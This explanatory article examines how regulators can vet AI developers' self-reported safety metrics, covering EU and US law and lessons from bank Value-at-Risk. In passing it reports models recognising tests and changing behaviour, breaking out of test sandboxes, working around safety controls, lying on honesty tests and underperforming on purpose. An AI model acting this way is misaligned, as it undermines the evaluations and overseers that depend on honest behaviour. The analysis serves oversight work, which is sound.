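# How regulators should vet new quantitative safety metrics submitted by AI developers

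## What is a single-number safety metric, and why would a regulator rely on one?

A safety metric is a number produced by a stated procedure and offered as evidence of how safe an AI system is. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publish dozens with each major model, in a document called a system card or model card. A metric might be the share of test scenarios in which the model broke a rule, the share of harmful requests it refused, or its score on a practical virology exam. Usually the developer designed the test, ran it and wrote up the result. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

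That card is more than 200 pages long, and a regulator has to use it to decide whether to allow a release, block it, or allow it with conditions. A single figure with a cutoff is appealing because it simplifies that decision. Whether the regulator can rely on the figure depends on what went into it.

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer in many steps without a person approving each one. The company has run the agent through 3,000 simulated office tasks and recorded no unsafe actions. It asks the regulator to accept "fewer than 1 unsafe action in 1,000 tasks" as grounds for release.

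### From a feared harm to a number

The submission responds to a worry that the agent, with access to a client's files and accounts, will do damage. It might delete records, use a password nobody gave it, or send private data to a stranger. Nobody can count "damage" before release, so the company narrows it to a construct, the property that the metric's designers want to measure. Here the construct is the agent's tendency to take unsafe actions, where "unsafe" means going beyond the permissions written into the task. Under this definition, an agent that has permission to delete a folder and deletes it a day too early has not acted unsafely. The definition also leaves out harms that nobody anticipated. AI safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, usually leave out unanticipated harms too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and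 colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 covered only risks that the designers had defined in advance.

Next the company needs tasks, so its engineers invent a firm with fake inboxes and invoices and generate 3,000 jobs inside it. These jobs leave out most of the conditions the agent will face in real use, such as old software, impatient users, sessions that last a week, and outsiders who plant instructions in an email to hijack the agent. Even if each of these appears somewhere in the 3,000 jobs, their proportions will differ from those in real use.

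Then the agent runs, and its outputs are everything it did and wrote during those runs. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a single run of a task is only one sample of the model's behavior. The outputs also come from one version of the model, with one set of tools and safeguards.

When a test produces thousands of transcripts, another AI model often grades them, and its grades may be more detailed than the published number. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 meant weak evidence of awareness, or awareness with no link to anything the model did, while scores of 6 or higher meant that the awareness shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic then published the share of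 transcripts that scored 6 or higher, which was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for its sibling Opus 5.5. This share does not distinguish a score of 1 from a 5, or a 6 from a 10.

The invented company's number is 0 divided by 3,000, a calculation that ignores severity. If the agent had forwarded an internal newsletter in one task and wiped a database in another, the two would have counted the same. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks they examined rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions of this kind. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the scale.

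Exposure drops out too, meaning how often the dangerous situation comes up in real use. For tests of refusal, Yu and colleagues propose putting it back with a multiplication:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model. It refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, and such requests made up about 5 in 10,000 real queries, which gives roughly 1 failure in 100,000 queries. Without the prevalence figure, nobody can get from "97.8% refused" to a frequency of anything outside the test. (Nor does a count of 0 show that the true rate is 0; how low a rate 3,000 clean runs can support is a matter of statistics.)

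The last element is the threshold, the value of the metric at which the decision changes. The test results don't determine it. The company chose 1 in 1,000, and if its clients give the agent a million tasks a day, a rate just under that threshold allows almost a thousand unsafe actions daily. Someone has to decide that this is tolerable, and the regulator can't tell from the number alone who decided or why.

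### Four kinds of metric

A capability score measures what a model can do. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities on Anthropic's own benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A high score is a warning about misuse, but also a selling point for people who defend networks. It does not measure how the model will use the skill.

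Rates of bad behaviour, such as the invented 0 in 3,000, concern that second matter. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. The rates in Pogorelec's report are 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop from 39% is large, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% may not reflect a real difference, and readers can't tell without knowing the number of scenarios.

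Such a rate also depends on the test that produced it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the same Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Neither 39% nor 21% is the model's overall rate, because the two tests counted different acts in different settings. Anthropic used a third denominator, completions, when it monitored its staff's own use of Mythos 5.1, and it caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of them.

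A third group of metrics measures how well safeguards resist misuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports how often the model answered harmful requests, both with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its refusals. According to the card, Grok refused almost all of them in chat. Changes in this kind of metric can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, than with Fable 5.1. That could mean fewer false alarms or a looser filter, and the number of blocks alone doesn't show which. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before.

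Composite indices merge many scores into one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines models' results on many benchmarks to place them on a single scale. Anthropic keeps an in-house variant, and had to revise its naming a day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview so that readers would not confuse the variant with the public leaderboard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded companies in a similar way in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scoring twelve developers' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%. Whoever chooses an index's components and weights partly determines the result.

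### Which developers tie release to a benchmark score

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that only two, those of xAI and the coding company Magic, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. In the versions METR quoted that December, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon described their thresholds in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat.

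xAI has since changed course. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, the cutoff on a virology test was still a placeholder, "X% (e.g. 15%)", next to a reference score of 22.1% for expert virologists. By August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) promised "quantitative thresholds", and two of them were conditions for deployment: the model had to lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The sections on risk assessment and acceptance in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, contain no such figures. They still refer to thresholds and risk tiers, but the final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

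Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), strong results on general tests of reasoning or software engineering trigger a deeper assessment. Microsoft then uses written descriptions to help rate the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It prefers descriptions to fixed numbers because they allow flexibility while the science is still developing. Anthropic also states its main biological thresholds in words. One is whether a model could functionally replace rare expert talent.

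### For and against numeric thresholds

A regulator can make only limited use of a threshold stated in words. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to the most important steps in the policies, including a pause in development, and concluded that such wording limits what outsiders can verify. If a company states how much risk it will accept, outsiders have a reference point and can see if the company later loosens that limit. None of the twelve policies scored as much as 25% on stating how much risk the company will accept.

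The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz ran into the same difficulty with Mythos 5.2. Graders had estimated that reproducing some expert teams' biology work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, but complained that no outsider knew what figure would have reached it. Thresholds defined in words can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Anthropic disclosed those changes, but it is harder to tell which of two paragraphs is stricter than to compare two numbers.

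Readers can also check a number, sometimes with just a calculator, in a way they can't check a phrase like "acceptable risk". In the table where Yu and colleagues apply their formula, two of the four results don't follow from the inputs printed beside them. They are correct only if the prevalence figures for violent and sexual content are swapped.

xAI's honesty criterion shows both sides of the matter. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's explanation that MASK results for its model Grok Code Fast 1 were no serious concern, since people would use the model for coding. The criterion had no exception for coding, and because it was a number in a published document, the critic could point to the gap at once. But the post also calls the thresholds nearly meaningless, and it is hard to disagree about a rule that passes a model which lies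 49% of the time.

A threshold can be precise and still be badly chosen. It can also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000" reads like a fact about the agent, when the evidence covers only 3,000 tasks in a made-up firm. Developers can also optimise for the threshold. Suppose a developer ran those tasks, found 40 unsafe actions, trained the agent on those failures and ran the same tasks again until the count reached 0. The final count would be accurate, but it would largely reflect that training. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people make it a target. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Microsoft admits one to its screening suite only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, so a cutoff written around a particular test may not last long.

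A number also doesn't stop a developer from reinterpreting the result. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored inside the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and used simulated people as targets. Both doubts are reasonable, but the use of simulated people was already a limitation before anyone ran the test, and a regulator could fairly ask why the company raised it only with the score. Numbers work better than verbal criteria when the developer commits in advance to the test, the cutoff and the consequence. If any of the three stays open until the results are in, the decision still depends on judgement.

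### What the regulator would have to check

Before debating the invented agent's result of 0 in 3,000, the regulator needs the metric's context of use, a written statement of which decision the metric supports, for which systems and under which conditions. Here, "Release of version 2 for office work, without access to payments" would be enough. Without such a statement, the developer may use the same figure a year later to support the release of version 3 with access to payments.

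Validation means gathering and judging evidence that the metric is fit for that use. One part is checking construct validity, the degree to which the score reflects the construct and not something else. For example, the agent may have behaved well because it recognised the fake firm as a test. Another part is gathering out-of-sample evidence, which consists of results on tests, models or conditions not used to design the metric or train the model. If the company did spend the spring training on its own 3,000 tasks, the regulator would learn more from 500 new ones than from another perfect run on the old set.

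Two further checks need an external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its claims. In a reproduction, the evaluator repeats the company's procedure, with the same tasks, grader and model version, and sees whether it also gets 0. This can catch lost runs, a broken grader or an arithmetic error, but not a poor choice of tasks, because the evaluator uses the same ones. In a replication, the evaluator tests the same claim with its own procedure. For example, it might write 500 new tasks in messier environments and find 4 unsafe actions, a rate of 8 in 1,000. The company's result of 0 in 3,000 may still be reproducible on the original tasks.

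## What does current law let regulators ask about a developer's metric?

As of December 2026, a European regulator could demand a lot of evidence about the hypothetical company's result of 0 in 3,000, while an American regulator could demand much less. Neither jurisdiction requires the company to get the metric approved before using the result to justify a release.

The European rules come from the EU's AI Act, which places safety duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide (Kodama and Chen, 2026), says these duties apply once a developer has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless regulators grant a waiver. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft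 and OpenAI among the signatories, and says xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance some other way and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

### What the EU Code requires of a test

Suppose the invented agent runs on a model that these rules cover, and its developer has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires tests to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test setting and free of methodological flaws. External validity means that the result can serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test.

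The glossary gives examples of how to show each of these. For internal validity, the company could point to a large enough sample, measures of statistical significance and power, test data kept out of training, repeated runs under varied conditions, or a close reading of transcripts. For external validity, it could document how the fake firm differs from a real office and how varied the tasks are. These are good things to ask about a new metric, but the glossary introduces them with "may be shown by, e.g.", so the company is free to rely on some and skip others.

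Appendix 3 also covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do or tends to do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the Code requires state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that testers try too little or that the model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the conditions of expected use, including the tools. For example, if clients will connect the office agent to their email, testers must give it email access too.

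The developer then writes this up in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. In the report, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Listing those conditions comes close to stating the context of use. Giving a model new tools is grounds for updating the report, so if the company gave version 3 access to payments, it could not simply reuse the old figure.

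The report must also include all relevant test results, an account of how the company scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. If the grader overlooked an unsafe action in 30 of the 3,000 runs, five random transcripts would miss all 30 about 95% of the time. The AI Office would have to read nearly 300 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It can ask for a larger sample, but it must first recognize that it needs one.

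The Model Report is due by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days late, provided the developer submits an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification for release but need not include the test results or samples, so the regulator may have to wait up to three weeks for the evidence behind that justification.

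### When a benchmark score removes the outside check

Signatories must also bring in qualified, independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. One applies when a developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but still can't appoint a suitable evaluator. The developer may then go ahead without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

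The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The Code sets three conditions, all of which the developer assesses:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
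- It knows of no other difference, for instance in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

Scores that a developer measured itself can help exempt it from independent testing. The reference model need not have gone through the full assessment if it went on sale before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

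In practice, the exception covers fewer models than it appears to. A company's newest flagship will usually outscore its predecessors, which rules it out, and the developer has to allow a wide safety margin for measurement error. Smaller or cheaper models are the most likely to qualify. But if the benchmark misses a relevant skill, one of these models can qualify with the problem undetected, and the person who might have found it is no longer involved.

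### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties for new models since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, according to the Commission's announcement of the Code.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. For the office agent, the Commission could request all 3,000 transcripts, the grader's instructions and a record of earlier runs on the same tasks. The developer risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

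If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also run tests to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets this access extend to everything the developer's own employees have, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. This helps evaluators check whether a score holds up on new tasks, because a developer that never sees the tasks can't train on them.

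Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigations if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, and it can make a developer's promised fixes binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it keep a model off the market, but only if it finds, on first examination, that the developer has broken the Act. A small sample or an unconvincing set of tasks might not be enough to support that finding.

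These are strong powers, and they mostly come into play after the developer has chosen its metric, run the test and decided to release.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies much more on developers' own promises. According to Kodama and Chen, it covers developers that have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses catastrophic risk. The framework is legally binding, and each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million. Developers must also publish transparency reports summarising their risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

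SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's Appendix 3 or to Article 92. An official in California could compare the 0 in 3,000 with what the company had promised, and could act if the company had lied about it. If its framework committed it to 3,000 tasks and it ran 300, that would be a violation. If the framework committed it to "appropriate testing", there would be little to enforce. A law that fines companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write loose ones. (xAI's framework lost its numeric conditions for deployment in June 2026, although nothing shows that SB 53 was the cause.)

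*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a dilemma in which rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design the risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. Together, these points are a good argument against writing a cutoff for a particular benchmark into a statute, but verification is the weaker part of the design. The report concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and it treats the level of detail in companies' frameworks as a choice the state still has to get right.

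New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it resembles California's SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report incidents. Singer and colleagues count Illinois as another state whose framework follows California's.

Newsom signed two further laws, on AI audits, on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out "covered" audits from then on. Neither law closes the gap for a new metric. BSA, a software trade association that opposed the bills, noted that SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit before deploying a system. The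 laws also define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without checking whether the procedure measures unsafe behaviour.

BSA called the scheme premature because California has no general audit requirement for private companies. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt national requirements.

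### A classified benchmark in Washington

The federal government has started to build its own metric. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days from 2 June to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

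Crossing the threshold has mild consequences. Developers that join a voluntary framework give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also gives no formal role in the designation to a developer's own figures, such as Anthropic's count of rediscovered vulnerabilities.

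Keeping the benchmark secret makes it hard to train models towards it, but also stops outsiders from checking it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside party with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict other work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that adding a step between developer and agency takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts,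 secure facilities and suitable staff.

This would help with errors, and somewhat less with independence. The centres have no stake in any developer's success, but they already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would be checking. They could take months to review the benchmark without delaying anyone, but their reviews of each model would have to fit around a 30-day window.

### How much evidence is enough, and who decides

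The EU Code comes closest to a standard for metrics, but its key terms are imprecise. Samples must be "large enough", access "adequate" and methods "appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The Code sets no minimum number of runs and no required level of confidence, so a developer could argue that 3,000 clean runs are enough, or that 300 are, and the AI Office would have no figure to cite in response.

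Some of this vagueness is sensible. The Code has to cover everything from quizzes to studies of whether a model helps novices, and no single sample size would suit them all. But many of the open choices aren't purely technical. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This defensible choice raises the measured danger. A developer that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for the same behaviour, and a reader who saw only the two scores would think that developer's model was less capable.

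Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such judgments, and that each developer record what it decided and why. She doesn't want regulators to prescribe the answers, because the technology changes too fast. The Office could compare the records across companies and challenge the outliers. That would make metrics much easier to question, though someone would still have to decide whether each choice was acceptable.

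At present the developer makes that decision first, by writing its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify and which must include a safety margin. If it uses an innovative method, the Code also requires it to record why it chose that method, and the AI Office can request the record. The Office may open a "structured dialogue" about a company's internal testing before it uses its formal powers, and the two sides would probably argue about a new metric there. But neither the Code nor Articles 91 to 93 contain a procedure for submitting a metric in advance and getting a decision on what it may be used for. If the AI Office accepted the rate of unsafe actions as evidence for office agents, the next developer to use it would have no ruling to cite and would have to make the case from the beginning.

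## What went wrong when bank regulators relied on Value-at-Risk?

Unlike the AI Office, bank regulators have had a procedure for approving a company's own metric since 1996. The metric was Value-at-Risk (VaR), the trading loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a stated share of days. If a bank reports a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on about 1 trading day in 100.

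VaR is attractive because it gives a single dollar figure for positions that depend on thousands of prices. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) describes how large banks adopted it in the early 1990s. It became banks' and regulators' main measure of market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move.

VaR marks where the worst 1% of days begins, but it doesn't measure how bad those days get. Suppose two portfolios each lose more than $10 million on exactly 10 days out of 1,000. The first loses $12 million on each of those days. The second, which earns steady fees by insuring other investors against a market crash, loses $11 million on nine of them and $801 million on the tenth. Both have a VaR of $10 million, so a regulator who sets requirements based on VaR alone will treat them the same.

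### How the 1996 rules worked

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards that national regulators then put into law. Its 1996 market-risk rules let banks use their own models to work out how much capital (roughly, shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they needed for their trading. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, give the basic formula:

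capital = multiplier × 10-day 99% VaR

The multiplier started at 3. Banks typically calculated the 10-day VaR by multiplying the one-day VaR by the square root of 10, so a one-day VaR of $10 million became a 10-day VaR of about $31.6 million. Multiplying that by 3 gave a capital requirement of about $95 million.

This gave banks a reason to report a low VaR. The Basel Committee responded with backtesting, which compares a model's past predictions with what then happened. Under its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counted its exceptions every quarter. These were the days, out of the latest 250 trading days (about a year), on which it lost more than its one-day VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three.

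A bank with four or fewer exceptions was in the green zone, and its multiplier stayed at 3. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rose in steps, by 0.40 for five exceptions and up to 0.85 for nine, unless the bank could show that the increase was unwarranted. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier rose to 4 almost automatically and the bank had to start improving its model. In serious cases, the supervisor could stop the bank from using the model for this purpose.

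Much of this design still looks good. The Committee fixed the test, the cutoffs and the consequences before any results came in, and in the yellow zone it put the burden of proof on the bank.

### How much a year of results can reveal

Anyone can check a count of exceptions, but it makes a weak test. If losses exceed VaR with probability *p* each day, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

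P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. For an accurate 99% model, *p* is 0.01, and the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model lands outside the green zone about 11% of the time through bad luck. For a model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions, *p* is 0.02 and the same sum comes to 43.9%. The backtest would raise no concern about that model in almost half of all years.

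The table gives the chance of landing in each zone, worked out from the probabilities that the Committee published.

| True share of days with a loss above VaR | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions, an accurate model would fall outside the green zone just 1.4% of the time, but the model with twice the permitted rate would stay in it 76.4% of the time. More data would help. With 1,000 days, the Committee's method for setting the boundary would start the yellow zone at 15 exceptions. An accurate model would then fall outside the green zone about 8% of the time, and the model with twice the permitted rate would stay in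 it about 10% of the time. But collecting 1,000 trading days of data takes four years, and by then the bank has different positions and probably a different model.

The Committee acknowledged at length that the test was weak. It chose three zones because no single cutoff kept both errors low, and it argued that a clear but imperfect rule was better than pure judgement or no incentive at all. That argument is fair when the penalty grows with the strength of the evidence. Bank supervisors could also compare each trading day's prediction with an actual profit or loss, an advantage that AI regulators mostly lack.

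### Calm years in the data

O'Brien and Szerszen, two Federal Reserve economists, studied how accurate banks' VaRs were during the financial crisis, which they dated from June 2007. They used confidential daily VaRs and trading results from five large US banks. For most of the banks, the data began in the early 2000s.

Before the crisis, the VaRs were too high. Of the four banks with enough earlier data, two had no exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR), and the others had them on 0.1% and 0.4% of days. Average VaR was roughly double the loss that the banks actually exceeded on 1% of days. During the crisis, the VaRs were too low. The five banks' losses exceeded VaR on 2.7%, 3.4%, 4.0%, 5.1% and 10.0% of days, rates that would produce roughly 7 to 25 exceptions in a 250-day backtest.

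Yet over the whole period, four of the five banks had exception rates statistically indistinguishable from 1%, so a reviewer who looked only at the long-run average would have found little wrong with them. Almost all the exceptions came during the crisis, when a bank most needs the capital. This clustering also violates the assumption, used to calculate the backtest's probabilities, that exceptions on different days are independent.

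One cause was that the banks estimated VaR from one to five years of past market movements, about three on average, so in mid-2007 most of the data came from calm markets. As conditions worsened, the banks' VaRs took months to reflect the change, while trading results swung from day to day.

The earlier good record was also partly due to how banks calculated their trading results. They included fees, commissions and interest in their daily results, but VaR covered only changes in the value of their positions. The extra income offset some trading losses and so reduced the number of exceptions. The Basel Committee warned in 1996 that fee income could mask problems with a model, but rules requiring banks to exclude such income from the test took effect only in 2013.

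A different model would have done somewhat better. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated alternative VaRs with GARCH, a statistical method that responds quickly to recent volatility. In the crisis, these had fewer exceptions than the banks' own VaRs, and the exceptions did not cluster. But there were still too many, and the estimates moved too much after large one-day results. Banks could therefore have avoided some of the failure by using models that adjusted faster, but part of it came from the difficulty of forecasting in a panic.

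The missing information about the worst days was a separate problem, and faster updating would not have solved it. At the bank with the most exceptions, the worst loss went beyond VaR by about 38 times the bank's average VaR for the crisis period. With a multiplier of 3, the capital formula gives about 9.5 times one-day VaR. If VaR was near its average that day, a single day's loss was about four times the capital that the formula required. In the backtest, that day counted as one exception, the same as a loss a dollar above VaR. (The Committee did tell supervisors that larger overshoots deserved more concern, but left this to their judgement.)

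### Lower equity, more exceptions

A bank can understate its risk in good faith if its data come from a calm period or its VaR leaves out tail losses. Begley and colleagues investigated whether banks also deliberately reported low VaRs to save capital.

One study used public filings to build a sample of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 497 bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter) from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% model should produce an average of 0.63 exceptions (days when the loss exceeds the model's estimate). The sample average was close to that, at 0.54, but it varied widely over time, from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. UBS had 25 exceptions in one quarter.

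The main test related each bank's equity, as a share of its assets at the start of a quarter, to the number of exceptions in that quarter. When equity fell by one standard deviation, a bank had 1.17 more exceptions, which is more than twice the sample average. More risk-taking alone should not raise the number of exceptions, because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on 1 day in 100.

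The comparison also controlled for permanent differences between banks, such as better modelling staff, and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter, so calm data that skewed every bank's model equally can't explain the result. It remains possible that the banks that lost equity in the crisis were also the ones whose models happened to get worse.

Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones, which falls between four exceptions and five. A bank just inside green has a strong reason to avoid another exception, because yellow brings extra compliance costs and a higher multiplier. A bank just inside yellow already bears many of those costs, so it has less reason to be careful. Banks just inside yellow had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside green. Some of that gap may reflect bad periods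 that continued, but it is hard to see why model quality would change so sharply at that boundary.

The link with equity was also stronger at banks with larger trading operations, after poor stock returns, and when the financial system was under stress. The evidence for intent is indirect, because the study includes no case of a bank caught choosing a false number. Banks can understate risk without fraud, since they have wide discretion over inputs such as expected volatility, and reported VaR responded less to past market volatility when a bank's equity was low. A bank can also change the model itself, as JPMorgan did in 2012 before its "London Whale" trading loss of about $6.2 billion.

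The penalties were small enough that a bank could gain by under-reporting its VaR. Suppose a bank's accurate one-day 99% VaR is $10 million and its daily results follow a bell curve. If it reports its 98% VaR instead, the figure is about $8.8 million, and its capital requirement falls from $95 million to about $83 million. The Committee chose the increase of 0.40 for five exceptions to offset an error of roughly this size, so a bank caught with five exceptions needs about $94 million, no more than if it had reported honestly. Averaged over every possible number of exceptions, with the increases applied automatically, the under-reporting bank needs about $92 million. The accurate bank needs about $96 million, because it too sometimes has enough exceptions by chance to be penalised. These figures leave out the burden of extra scrutiny and the benefit of delay, which is greatest for a bank that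 is short of capital now and hopes to raise it more cheaply next year.

AI developers could face a similar incentive. They are under the most pressure to report a low rate of unsafe actions when a release is late or a competitor is ahead, and any penalty for a misleading figure comes after the launch.

### Did similar models make the crisis worse?

The fourth suspected cause is a feedback loop among banks. If many banks use similar models and limits, a market shock could raise all their VaRs at once. They would then all sell assets to get back under their limits, which would push prices down further and raise VaR again.

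Some evidence suggests that banks' VaR models were similar. Three of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied used the same basic method, historical simulation, which applies past market movements to current positions. Correlations between banks' VaRs ranged from −0.11 to 0.71 before the crisis and from 0.58 to 0.82 during it.

O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that these correlations support the forced-selling explanation, which requires VaRs that react quickly to the market. The banks' VaRs moved together because they were all rising slowly over several months. The spiral may have happened through other channels, but this evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on calm data or incentives. The similarity still matters to a supervisor who judges a model by comparing it with other banks' models, because the comparison won't expose the error when all the models depend on the same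 calm years.

### The case for VaR

Defenders of VaR point out that it was only one input, and Begley and colleagues' figures support them. In 2008, the capital charge based on VaR averaged $1.7 billion per bank, or 4.1% of its core (tier 1) capital, and the highest share was 13.3%. A better trading-risk metric would have helped but could not have made up for shortages of capital elsewhere in the bank.

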